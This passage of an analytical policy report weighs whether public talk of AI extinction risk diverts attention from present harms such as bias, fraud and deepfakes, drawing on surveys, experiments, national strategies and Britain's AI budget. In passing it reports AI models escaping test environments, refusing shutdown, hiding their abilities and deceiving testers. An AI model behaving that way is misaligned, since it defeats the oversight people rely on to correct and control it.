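   - Technology executives dominate the public debate on AI policy and use it to advocate self-regulation.
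   - AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
   - Political leaders aim their legislative proposals at systems that may exist one day.
2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, the discussion distracts from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so Swoboda and colleagues examined them. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

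Funding for generative AI rose to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times its 2022 level, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than fear of extinction. Executives are prominent in the debate, though academics, politicians and civil society groups also signed the 2023 statement. Tobacco and energy companies dominated their own policy debates by playing down risks, which suggests that large companies don't need a story about catastrophe to gain influence. Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives who lobby for self-regulation can distract from present harms, but attribute this to ordinary commercial interest.

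They found little evidence that companies consistently steer discussion towards future risks. When Google's Gemini model produced historically inaccurate and biased images in early 2024, the company took the feature offline because a present harm was damaging its brand. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

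The second premise assumes that attention is fixed, so one problem can gain it only if another loses it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this, because someone who starts to worry about extinction may then worry about other risks too. But they concede that some distraction is possible. For instance, a government concerned about bias might pay to remove prejudiced and toxic text from training data, while one concerned about loss of control might consider that a waste of money.

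They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. Their case is strongest on causes, because each of the four effects has a plausible explanation that doesn't involve talk of extinction. It is weaker on whether politicians did less about present harms as a result. The laws from California and Washington show that politicians can act on them while other people discuss catastrophe, but not how much more they would have done otherwise. Readers may also want evidence from people with less at stake, since one of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development.

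### The visibility gap

The argument is stronger when it doesn't assume that anyone is using catastrophe as a diversion. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) describe a "visibility gap" between the harms that researchers have documented and the speculative risks that prominent governance initiatives discuss. For *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, they reviewed 167 papers on foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other products are built, and sorted the harms into 14 categories that affect individuals, society or the natural world. Many of the papers dealt with bias and discrimination. They argue that narrow technical ideas of safety and talk of global catastrophe instead dominated the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit and the Hiroshima process of the G7 group of rich democracies.

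Domínguez Hernández and colleagues give two reasons why governments might overlook well-documented harms. The first is that many harms are indirect. Officials can measure the energy used to train a model, but they are much less likely to notice unfair treatment of the workers who label its data. The second is that a moderate harm to the environment may affect billions of people while remaining hard to perceive. They therefore distrust methods such as expected loss, which require a number for each harm.

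The other reason is unequal power. A few companies control the data, computing capacity and skills that these models require, while the communities AI harms most have little say in decisions about it. On this view, catastrophic risks get more attention because of who sets the agenda, even if everyone setting it is sincere.

Definitions can also crowd out present harms. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), researchers and organisations that define the field by its most advanced future systems and their catastrophic outcomes push bias, misinformation and privacy to its margins. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts, for concentrating on technical remedies. Engineers have long traced accidents in software-based systems to interactions between technology, people and organisations, and a report with this focus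 will miss much of what causes them. A government that adopts a narrow definition may then hire staff to fit it. AISI's remit does not include bias, which fits this pattern but doesn't prove that a definition was the cause.

The visibility gap is better documented in academic research than in government policy. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues systematically coded academic papers but not government documents, so their account of what governments neglected rests on their reading of a few initiatives. An international summit may also be the wrong place to look for evidence of neglect. Swoboda and colleagues compare the British summit to climate summits, which put global warming ahead of local air pollution without anyone concluding that governments ignore air pollution. Finally, governments might neglect data labellers even if nobody discussed superintelligence.

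Some critics deny that there is a serious catastrophic risk. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that none of the expected precursors, such as recursive self-improvement, had appeared, while job losses, bias and concentrated computing power were already demonstrable. That was easier to defend in 2025, before AISI warned about recursive self-improvement and some models escaped their test environments. These developments weaken an argument that relied on the absence of warning signs, though they don't establish that a catastrophe is likely.

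### What alarming headlines do to readers

If talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms, those who have just read about it should care less about those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this part of the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select only the convenient results afterwards.

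The researchers divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group's headlines were about existential threats from AI, another's were about immediate harms, and the third's were about benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

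Study 1, in February 2024, asked 3,000 Americans how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this "capability" question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. In Study 2, that May, they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons one question about how likely each outcome was within ten years and another about its impact if it occurred. Study 3, in June, put all three questions to 4,800 Americans.

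The table shows the change in average ratings among people who read the existential headlines. The P-values are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses, and a value below 0.05 is the usual standard for treating a result as more than chance.

| What people rated | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
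| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

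The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in Study 1 they slightly increased it. Whatever they had read, participants in Study 3 thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing the immediate ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally.

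The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after adjustment. It is the largest change in the table, and the distraction argument predicts such a fall. Study 3 didn't reproduce it. The published figures for Study 3 imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as Study 2's is unlikely among the Americans sampled. But half the participants in Study 2 were British and none in Study 3 were, so the question is less settled for Britain.

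The design also limits what the results can show. Participants read five headlines once, whereas newspaper readers may see such stories for years. The control group read nothing, so comparisons with it don't show what happens when an editor runs a story about extinction instead of one about biased hiring. Participants also rated each harm separately, so they could give high scores to both.

### From opinions to budgets

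A person can worry about extinction and fraud at the same time, but a government has to divide limited money, staff and time between them. If a finance ministry allocates £50 million to testing frontier models, that money can't also go to fighting fraud. A tester who spends the week on pathogens can't also audit a benefits system, and debating superintelligence for an hour leaves less time to debate deepfakes. Public opinion may influence these choices, but so do lobbying, international commitments and ministers' own interests, none of which Hoes and Gilardi studied.

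In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present problems. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, citing the study as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true", although the study tested only what individuals think. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) discusses the experiments alongside the visibility gap and treats the effects on agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions.

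*The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) examines a neighbouring debate by comparing research on the moral status of machines, including whether robots should have rights, with research on algorithmic harm. The two fields produced similar numbers of publications but differed substantially in funding and in how far they had entered policy. The comparison did not show that the more speculative work on moral status displaces research on algorithmic harm. Robot rights are not a catastrophic risk, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that counting articles or headlines is a poor way to find out where money goes.

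A fall in the share of spending on present harms does not by itself show crowding out. In a hypothetical case, a department spends £60 million of its £100 million AI budget on present harms. After an alarming incident, the Treasury adds £50 million, all for frontier testing. The share for present harms falls from 60% to 40%, but the amount stays the same. Efforts to protect people from present harms would have lost money only if the Treasury would otherwise have given them part of the new funding, or if it took that funding from other services that protect the same people. To establish crowding out, a researcher would need to know what the government would have done without the alarm, and nobody has shown this convincingly in either direction.

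### The reverse complaint

People who prepare for disasters often feel that attention to present harms crowds out their work. A fraud victim who gets her money back knows that the government helped her, but nobody can name the people saved by preventing an epidemic. If voters reward relief more than prevention, a politician who wants to be re-elected has good reason to spend the next pound on relief, even when prevention would avoid a larger expected loss.

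Some indirect evidence suggests that electoral pressure helps keep politicians focused on present harms. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments already thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones, so politicians who follow public opinion will tend to start with immediate harms. Swoboda and colleagues, who reject the distraction argument, think electoral considerations help keep political leaders focused on present-day problems. Britain's review of the Online Safety Act, which followed parliamentarians' warnings about superintelligence, is consistent with this.

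*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), written by a team from campaign and policy groups, reports that messages about extinction haven't produced sustained public pressure. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and can't easily connect the danger to their own lives. Concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health, and the team tested such messages on 1,063 respondents. Campaigners who use them may win wider support for regulation, but a law passed because of worries about chatbots and jobs won't necessarily address pathogens.

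In California, Newsom signed the deepfake bills and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. He said that the vetoed bill could burden the state's AI companies and hinder innovation, and that it overlooked smaller, specialised models which might prove just as disruptive. So although his decisions look like favouring relief for present harms over prevention, concern for growth seems to have done more to stop the bill than concern for deepfake victims. None of this evidence measures votes, so the idea that voters neglect prevention of AI disasters is still an assumption, though a reasonable one.

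Both complaints can be true of the same government, because they may concern different resources. Catastrophic risks can dominate a summit while the country's parliament spends its time on harms that have already produced victims and angry constituents.

### What experts put first

A European panel suggests that experts do not prioritise catastrophic risks more than the public does. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, conducted a Policy Delphi, an anonymous survey in several rounds designed to bring out disagreements rather than force a consensus. They invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions, and 29 took part in two rounds between April and June 2024. The first round had 22 respondents and the second had 19, with 12 people answering both. Only two respondents in the first round came from industry, and one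 in the second.

In the first round, respondents rated how large the risks from AI would be over the next two decades, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (extreme). The average was just under 4 (significant), but only 18% chose "extreme". Respondents also chose up to three risks as the most prominent for democratic societies. Concentration of power in AI companies came first with 55%, followed by disinformation with 46% and discrimination with 41%.

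The 18% and the 55% come from different questions, so it is fairer to compare answers within the second question. There, 23% chose the safety and security of advanced AI systems, seven fewer people out of 22 than chose concentration of power. The question's mention of democratic societies probably drew respondents towards monopolies and disinformation, which threaten democracy in obvious ways.

The gap almost disappeared when the panel ranked tasks for governments instead of risks. Ensuring that AI systems are transparent, fair and trustworthy came first, with an average rank of 2.8, where 1 was best. Guaranteeing the safety of advanced models through evaluations and restrictions had an average rank of 3.0. Experts who worried more about power and disinformation than about frontier models were apparently willing to have governments work on both.

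Experts in a larger and more recent survey gave catastrophe more weight. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, using the five levels of severity described earlier. The experts expected the most severe harm over five years from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power and false information. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. Five risks stayed above 10% with practical safeguards, including inequality and unemployment, which most people would call a present harm.

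These numbers depend heavily on the definition of catastrophe. An outcome counted if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equivalent, and they present the results as a summary of beliefs, not as measured frequencies. The two surveys also used different panels and questions, so comparing them can't show that expert opinion changed between 2024 and 2025. But concentrated power and false information rank among the leading concerns in both, and neither concern falls clearly under just present harms or just catastrophic risks.

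Some AI experts think that catastrophic risks are generally overstated but that technical researchers should still be concerned about them. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he contacted. He found that 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

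Better evidence might narrow some of the disagreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what, and much less over values. But ministers, unlike podcast guests, have to divide a budget, and two who accept the same forecast could still disagree about whether people who are suffering now should come first.

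### When small harms add up

Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that present harms can themselves lead to catastrophe. This challenges the assumption in the argument so far that the two are separate and compete. Most writing on existential risk describes a "decisive" event, such as a superintelligent system that escapes control and destroys humanity or permanently cripples it. She also describes an "accumulative" route, in which smaller disruptions build up until society can no longer recover from a shock.

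The process has three stages. First, AI causes serious but limited harms, such as manipulation, disinformation, discrimination, mass surveillance and job losses. These harms then interact and gradually weaken democratic institutions, markets and people's trust in one another. Finally, a shock that a healthier society would have survived sets off failures that spread from one system to the next, until the collapse is irreversible.

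A hypothetical example shows how present harms could make a later disaster far worse. Years of fabricated recordings lead people to distrust the news, automated decisions turn some of them against public services, and unemployment reduces the taxes that pay for repairs. When a cyberattack then cuts off electricity for a week, many people ignore official instructions because they no longer believe them.

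If Kasirzadeh is right, a programme against disinformation or fraud also makes a later collapse less likely, a benefit that ordinary accounting leaves out. Critics who work on present harms would then be reducing existential risk, and people who worry about extinction would have reason to support them. Other writers exclude this route by definition. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, reserves the term "existential catastrophe" for a single decisive event, but a government shouldn't care much about the label if the outcome is equally permanent.

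The accumulative hypothesis is harder to use in a budget than to accept in principle. It depends on critical thresholds beyond which society can't recover, and Kasirzadeh leaves others to set their values. Without those values, a department could claim that almost any present harm contributes to the end of civilisation, and its rivals could deny it just as easily. Societies also repair themselves, so harms don't always accumulate. And fighting disinformation does nothing to stop a decisive catastrophe, so governments would still have to decide how much to spend on risks from frontier models.

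### Measures that serve both aims

Some measures use the same law or the same staff to reduce both present harms and catastrophic risks. How much the work overlaps depends on details that are easy to get wrong.

A duty to report AI failures, for example, could reveal both a new type of fraud and a model that had evaded its controls. But if companies only had to report injuries and financial losses, the duty would not cover a model that broke out of a test environment and harmed nobody, and a threshold of mass casualties would exclude fraud. A system meant to address both present harms and catastrophic risks needs to collect reports of common small harms and rare near misses, with staff who can tell which reports are urgent.

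A law that lets outside experts examine a model before release allows them to test both whether it helps with cyberattacks and whether it gives discriminatory answers, but the tests have less in common. Experts can test for dangerous capabilities in a secure laboratory. To test for unfair decisions, they also need to know how a particular employer or benefits office uses the system, and that information may not exist until after release. A testing body that sees models only before release will therefore focus more on catastrophic risk, even if its remit covers both.

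Liability makes companies pay for damage they cause, which gives them a reason to prevent it. It works best when a victim can identify the harm, the company responsible and the connection between them. Fraud and discrimination cases can meet these conditions, though often with difficulty. In a catastrophe, the damage could exceed everything the company owns, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it too little. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers were willing to price the risk.

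Whistleblower protection may be the easiest way to address both present harms and catastrophic risks, because the same rule protects an engineer who reports a biased hiring tool and one who reports a dangerous capability. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that restrictive agreements could keep staff from warning regulators about safety risks. Making such agreements unenforceable by law would cost little and wouldn't require ministers to decide first which risk is worse.

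All four measures need people to enforce them. In the European Delphi, 84% of second-round respondents said that sufficient resources for the EU's AI Office and national authorities were important for regulation to keep up with new developments. Four in five opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation. If a government passes shared measures without funding enforcement, its officials will still have to choose between present harm and catastrophic risk when they decide which reports to read and which cases to pursue.

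### Where the aims compete

Programmes on present harms and catastrophic risks compete most for people who understand advanced models well enough to test them. They don't compete for every specialist, since a biologist who assesses pathogen risks is unlikely to be the best person to audit housing decisions. But both programmes need machine-learning engineers, and governments already struggle to match private salaries. Training more engineers would take a few years to ease the shortage, too late for the staffing decisions ministers must make now.

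Legislative time is just as hard to share. A single bill could cover deepfakes and frontier testing, and supporters of one part might then back the other. But the bill would also face opponents of either part, and a dispute over one part could delay the whole bill, as happened with Britain's data bill. Two separate bills would avoid this, but parliament might not have time for both.

Governments face a conflict over open-weight models that more money wouldn't resolve. People who download these models can remove their safeguards, so a government worried about misuse may want to restrict the most capable ones. But one worried about concentrated power may want to keep them available, because open models give universities, small companies and public bodies an alternative to a few large suppliers.

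The European panel was divided over severely restricting increasingly capable models, including open-source ones, on grounds of safety. Of the 22 respondents, 48% considered such restrictions desirable, 24% considered them undesirable, and the rest were neutral. Only three thought them likely or very likely in the next few years. One respondent objected that safety was too narrow a perspective and that policy on open AI should deal with concentrations of power, the risk the panel had named most often. A legislature could limit the conflict between safety and competition by restricting only models that fail a test for dangerous capabilities. It would still have to decide how dangerous a model must be before preventing its misuse matters more than keeping an alternative to the largest companies.

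## How to tell what a strategy really puts first

Governments rarely say which AI risks they would neglect if they had to choose, so outsiders have to infer it from strategy texts, budgets, institutions' remits and legal requirements. The evidence gets stronger in that order, because each commitment is usually harder to make and to undo than the one before. A minister can rewrite a strategy in a few weeks, but cutting a budget line takes money away from someone, closing an institution means dismissing its staff, and repealing a law normally requires a vote in parliament.

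The order is only a rule of thumb, because a well-funded laboratory may protect more people than a law that nobody enforces. Each kind of evidence can also mislead in its own way.

### What the text says

The simplest way to measure a text is to read and rate it. Iluobe and Selvan rated their 14 African strategies on four dimensions. A document's "tone" could be enthusiastic, cautious or instrumental (treating AI as a development tool that needs managing). "Development emphasis" measured how strongly the document presented AI as a source of growth and better public services. "Safety and risk" measured how prominent risks and governance were, and "framework depth" measured how specific the document was about institutions, monitoring and enforcement.

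They divided safety into two kinds. *Proximate safety* covers fairly tractable, near-term risks from AI systems already in use, such as disinformation, surveillance misuse, biased algorithms and cybercrime. *Structural safety* covers longer-term risks that may grow as systems become more capable, including power concentrated in a few states or companies, weaker democratic accountability, and advanced systems whose goals conflict with human welfare. Proximate safety is close to what other writers call present harm. Structural safety overlaps only partly with catastrophic risk, because it includes gradual political change and its definition doesn't mention AI-assisted weapons.

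All 14 strategies rated high on development, but only Nigeria's and Morocco's rated high on safety. Six rated low on safety and the other six fell in between. Nigeria's strategy has a formal framework for assessing risks, and Kenya's discusses job losses and the power of online platforms. Iluobe and Selvan suggest that most strategies concentrate on proximate safety because near-term harms have identifiable victims and fit the kinds of regulation governments already know, whereas concentrated power is hard to address with a specific measure.

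Ratings also depend on which texts a researcher chooses. Iluobe and Selvan separately rated 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from ten African governments and the African Union. Nine countries had ratings for both their strategy and their public statements. Safety was less prominent in the statements than in the strategy for four of them (Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda), and more prominent only for South Africa. Ethiopia's strategy rated medium to high on safety, but its public statements rated low.

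The ratings have other weaknesses. Each strategy gets a single safety rating, so a document could score high by discussing privacy and bias at length, even if it never mentions loss of control. The rating for framework depth hardly distinguishes the documents, since 13 of the 14 received "substantive". Iluobe and Selvan don't report testing whether a second reader would give the same ratings. They warn that strategies often include goals a government can't soon achieve, and that how a government presents AI in public may not reflect what it implements. Their study is therefore good evidence of the priorities these governments want to project, but much weaker evidence of what they do.

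### Scoring texts by software

Reading policies by hand is slow, and American legislatures alone have introduced hundreds of AI bills in the past few years. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that scores a policy in four steps on five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy.

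1. The researchers wrote 31 short definitions of things a policy might cover, such as testing before release or export controls, and assigned each to one of the five goals.
2. Software cuts the policy into overlapping passages of 200 words. It converts each passage and each definition into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. It calculates how close every passage is to every definition and keeps the highest result for each definition.
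4. It combines these results into a score for each goal, using weights that the researchers chose. Testing counts for 25% of the safety score, for example, and whistleblower protection for 10%.

The researchers interviewed 24 experts about the design, but the experts found the weights too abstract to criticise as numbers. The researchers acknowledge that the weights are therefore largely their own judgement, and they have published the code so that others can change the weights.

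In a first test, the tool scored 73 of 91 well-known policies (80%) highest on the goal the researchers had assigned them. That rate is somewhat inflated, because the same policies had helped to shape the definitions. The researchers then ran the tool on 883 other American documents. It assigned about the same number of documents to antitrust, to rights and to industrial policy as two commercial language models did, but the tool and the models may have put different documents in each group.

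The tool is worst at separating safety from national security. The 20 policies filed under safety averaged 53.3 on safety and 54.7 on national security. Carvão and colleagues regard this overlap as a real feature of AI policy, since protecting a model from hackers serves both goals. They may be right, but the overlap means a government could shift its attention from safety to national security without much change in its scores. The five goals also don't separate present harm from catastrophic risk. Bias falls under rights, but the safety goal covers everything from harm to a user's mental health to catastrophic system failure.

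Ordinary chatbots give more extreme scores than the researchers' tool. The tool gave the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms, 50 for antitrust and 39 for industrial policy, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave it 100 and 2.5. An official who asks a chatbot what a bill prioritises may therefore learn little more than the bill's main theme.

The tool's most serious limitation is that it detects topics, not legal force. A clause that requires safety tests and a clause that exempts companies from them can get the same score. Such software can help an analyst find the relevant passages in hundreds of bills, but someone still has to read those passages.

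### China's framework and its two first priorities

Some documents cover so many risks that readers can't tell from the text which ones come first. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026 by TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, sorts risks into three classes. *Inherent* risks come from the technology itself and include false output, biased algorithms, and models that deceive their testers. *Application* risks arise in use, for instance from AI agents, robots and automated cyberattacks. *Secondary* risks affect society as a whole and include effects on its structure and culture, as well as the possibility that AI escapes human control.

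OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, contrasts this breadth with the debate in the US Congress, which focuses on how powerful a model is. The Chinese list also includes threats to the state's ideology, damage to cultural diversity, and foreign export controls that cut off chip supplies. A risk in this framework can be a danger to people, to the government or to Chinese industry.

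Its opening principles make promoting AI innovation the "first priority", but they also make preventing safety risks both the starting point and the ultimate purpose. A reader could quote either as proof of what China puts first, so a statement of priorities may settle little. The day after the release, a foreign ministry spokesperson said Beijing put equal emphasis on development and security, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

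Counting pages doesn't help much either, because a strategy can spread its discussion of one risk across several sections. In the Chinese text, secondary risks take up about two pages and application risks about six, but loss of control also comes up outside the pages on secondary risks. Models that evade shutdown appear under inherent risks, agents that launch attacks on their own appear under application risks, and a separate appendix of about nine pages covers the management of agents.

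Comparing editions is more informative, because the issuing body and the type of document stay the same. The 2024 edition said only that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the 2025 edition described a sudden leap in intelligence that could come before this, and made preventing loss of control a principle. The 2026 edition adds reported cases of models that refused to shut down or hid their abilities. Concern about catastrophe has clearly grown in these texts, though the older concerns remain.

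The framework has limited authority. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treats the previous edition as a statement of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. Law scholar Wen Yuheng said in an interview that the new edition is guidance, not mandatory law, although regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). The framework has also not been fully put into practice. An official from a centre under China's internet regulator said that regular specialist testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and weak safeguards was urgently needed (央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026).

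### What the budget funds

Spending is stronger evidence of a government's priorities than words, because money spent on one thing can't be spent on another. To compare two sums, a reader needs to know the period each covers, whether the money is new, and what it will pay for. Britain's Budget of October 2026 shows how hard it can be to find this out.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the measures the chancellor, John Healey, announced before the Budget. The main sums are below.

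| Measure | Amount | Period given |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, for testing and research | £120 million extra | None |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | None |
| Centre to find cyber vulnerabilities | £70 million | None |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | None |
| Work on how AI will change jobs | £10 million a year | Yearly, no end date |
| AI Economics Institute | £23 million extra | Three years |
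| Sovereign AI Fund and its procurement scheme | £120 million extra | None |
| Local partnerships, chip-design academy and innovation prize | £63 million | None |

How AISI's £120 million compares with the funding for the work on jobs depends on how long AISI has to spend it. AISI would get 12 times as much a year if it had to spend the money in one year, four times as much over three years (£40 million a year), and only 2.4 times as much over five. News reports can easily leave out the period. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gave £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a biosecurity laboratory, with no period for either. The laboratory is part of the £165 million initiative, and the other £65 million is for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures.

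The extra money is also hard to judge without knowing AISI's existing budget. Associated Press put CAISI's $10 million a year at one-eighth of AISI's budget, which implies about $80 million a year for AISI, or roughly £60 million at an illustrative rate of $1.30 to the pound. The new money would then be a large increase for a small institution, tripling AISI's yearly budget if it covered one year and raising it by about two-thirds if it covered three.

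The table's four measures against security threats total £415 million. The Sovereign AI Fund, its procurement scheme and the three smaller growth measures total £183 million, so security gets more than twice as much as growth on this list. This comparison depends on how each measure is classified, though. The procurement scheme will pay for AI security and assurance as well as health projects, and HM Treasury argues that better security will encourage investment and growth.

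More importantly, the list contains only new announcements, which are part of what the government spends on AI. The money for the Sovereign AI Fund tops up an existing budget, and the list includes no total for data centres, public computing capacity or the electricity they need. Governments can also encourage AI companies through tax relief or planning permission, which add little or nothing to a spending table. The package shows that ministers wanted to add more to security than to growth that autumn, but it can't show that Britain spends more on AI security than on AI growth. A researcher would need both totals over the same years to make that comparison.

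Downing Street puts the Budget's new AI security money at £500 million, but the Treasury lists £415 million. The difference may come from money announced separately or from a broader definition of security. Until the government publishes a breakdown, the individual measures are safer to use than the headline figure.

Few measures in the package address present harms. The cyber measures, worth £130 million, should help against attacks that already happen, and the £10 million a year is a response to workers' fears of losing their jobs. No measure mentions deepfake abuse, discrimination or wrong automated decisions. Police forces, courts and regulators may still deal with these harms from their ordinary budgets, where the spending isn't labelled "AI". Frontier testing has no such existing budget, so an AI budget will tend to make catastrophic risk look better funded relative to present harm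 than it is.

Some of the resources aren't public money. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, more than the government's own contribution to the whole initiative. The companies set the price of those credits, so providing them may cost much less than their face value. A laboratory set up to protect the public will also depend partly on two companies whose models AISI tests.

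### What an institution's remit includes

A remit is the set of tasks an institution exists to perform. It shapes a government's priorities for longer than a single budget does, because it determines which specialists the institution hires and what they look for. AISI's remit, which has changed since 2023, leaves out bias, so little of the extra £120 million is likely to pay for tests for discrimination.

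A researcher can assess an institution's remit by reading its founding documents and checking its powers, staff and published work. The remit alone may overstate what the institution can do, as it does for AISI, which can test only the models that developers agree to provide. A gap in one institution's remit may just mean that another body has the task, so a fair judgement requires looking at all the relevant institutions.

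The World Internet Conference report attempts such a survey for 24 countries, from the United States, China and Britain to Ethiopia and Viet Nam. It measures their readiness to govern frontier AI across six dimensions, with 22 indicators and 130 yes-or-no questions. Researchers answered each question using public evidence, such as laws, official notices or inspection records, and used the answers to place each country in one of five tiers on each indicator. The top two tiers indicate "relatively stable arrangements".

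Countries do best on institutions and organisation, where 51% of the ratings fall in the top two tiers. Monitoring and response follows with 44%, then international coordination with 41%, verification and compliance with 36%, and technical safety and evaluation with 34%. Accountability comes last with 27%. The two most widespread capabilities are setting standards and monitoring signs of risk, each with stable arrangements in 16 of the 24 countries. Fourteen have stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies and sharing evaluation methods.

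On eight of the 22 indicators, fewer than 30% of countries have such arrangements.

| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Controls on the deployment of risky systems | 5 of 24 |
| Oversight of data, supply chains and open-source AI | 5 of 24 |
| Reporting of incidents and near misses | 6 of 24 |
| Registers of AI systems, audits and detection of abnormal behaviour | 6 of 24 |
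| Clear division of legal responsibility | About a quarter |
| Government's own organisation, resources and capacity to implement | 7 of 24 |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | 7 of 24 |
| Mutual recognition of certificates and cross-border enforcement | Fewer than 30% |

Countries do best overall on institutions and organisation, the dimension that includes resources and capacity to implement. Yet many governments have evidently issued rules and standards without giving anyone the means to apply them. A reader who checked only whether an institution existed would miss this.

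The results are less informative about how countries balance present harm against catastrophic risk. The report links each broad type of risk to several indicators, and three of the five for catastrophic risk (adversarial testing, deployment controls and cross-border warnings) also appear under misuse and crime. A country that is weak on these three is poorly prepared for both AI-enabled fraud and a dangerous model that spreads across borders, so its weakness isn't evidence that it chose one over the other.

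The source warrants caution. Every member of the writing group works at a Chinese university or research institute or at the World Internet Conference itself, and China is one of the countries they assessed. Contributors include Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu, which have an interest in how governments regulate them, alongside foreign members such as the British Standards Institution. The report doesn't publish overall scores or a ranking, which leaves less room to favor any one country. It also sets out the rules for its tiers so others can check them.

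The method also has limits. A "no" means the researchers found no public evidence by 31 August 2026, so a secretive government may look less prepared than it is. The assessment leaves out military AI. France, Germany and Italy each get credit for the same EU regulations. Only three of the 24 countries are lower-middle- or low-income, too few to support general claims about poorer countries.

### What the law compels

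A statutory duty is usually the strongest evidence of a priority, because a government that creates one accepts a burden on companies, itself or both, and gives courts a reason to enforce it. How much a law reveals about priorities depends on whom it binds, at what threshold it applies, what the penalty is, whether it is in force, and whether anyone has enforced it. Counting AI laws is a poor measure because it ignores these differences.

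The World Internet Conference assessment includes an indicator for laws, policies and ethical rules. This indicator rightly gives law and enforcement more weight than strategies and statements of principle. A country with only a national strategy and a set of ethical principles reaches the fourth tier from the top. The top tier requires binding obligations already in force, including for general-purpose or generative models, and at least one decision against a specific AI product.

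The second tier is much easier to reach. A country qualifies if it has any one of six kinds of AI legislation and has investigated at least one AI product. One of the six kinds includes bills that the legislature hasn't yet passed and laws that promote AI without imposing obligations. A government could therefore qualify as having "relatively stable arrangements" with only a draft bill and a single investigation. Even so, only a little over half of the countries reached the top two tiers.

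The assessment also excludes general laws on cybersecurity and data protection unless they mention AI. This keeps the comparison manageable, but it understates protection against present harms. Someone rejected by a biased hiring system may be able to sue under a discrimination law that predates the system, but no body of law that old deals with a model that resists shutdown. A count of AI-specific laws could therefore make a country that protects people well through general law look neglectful.

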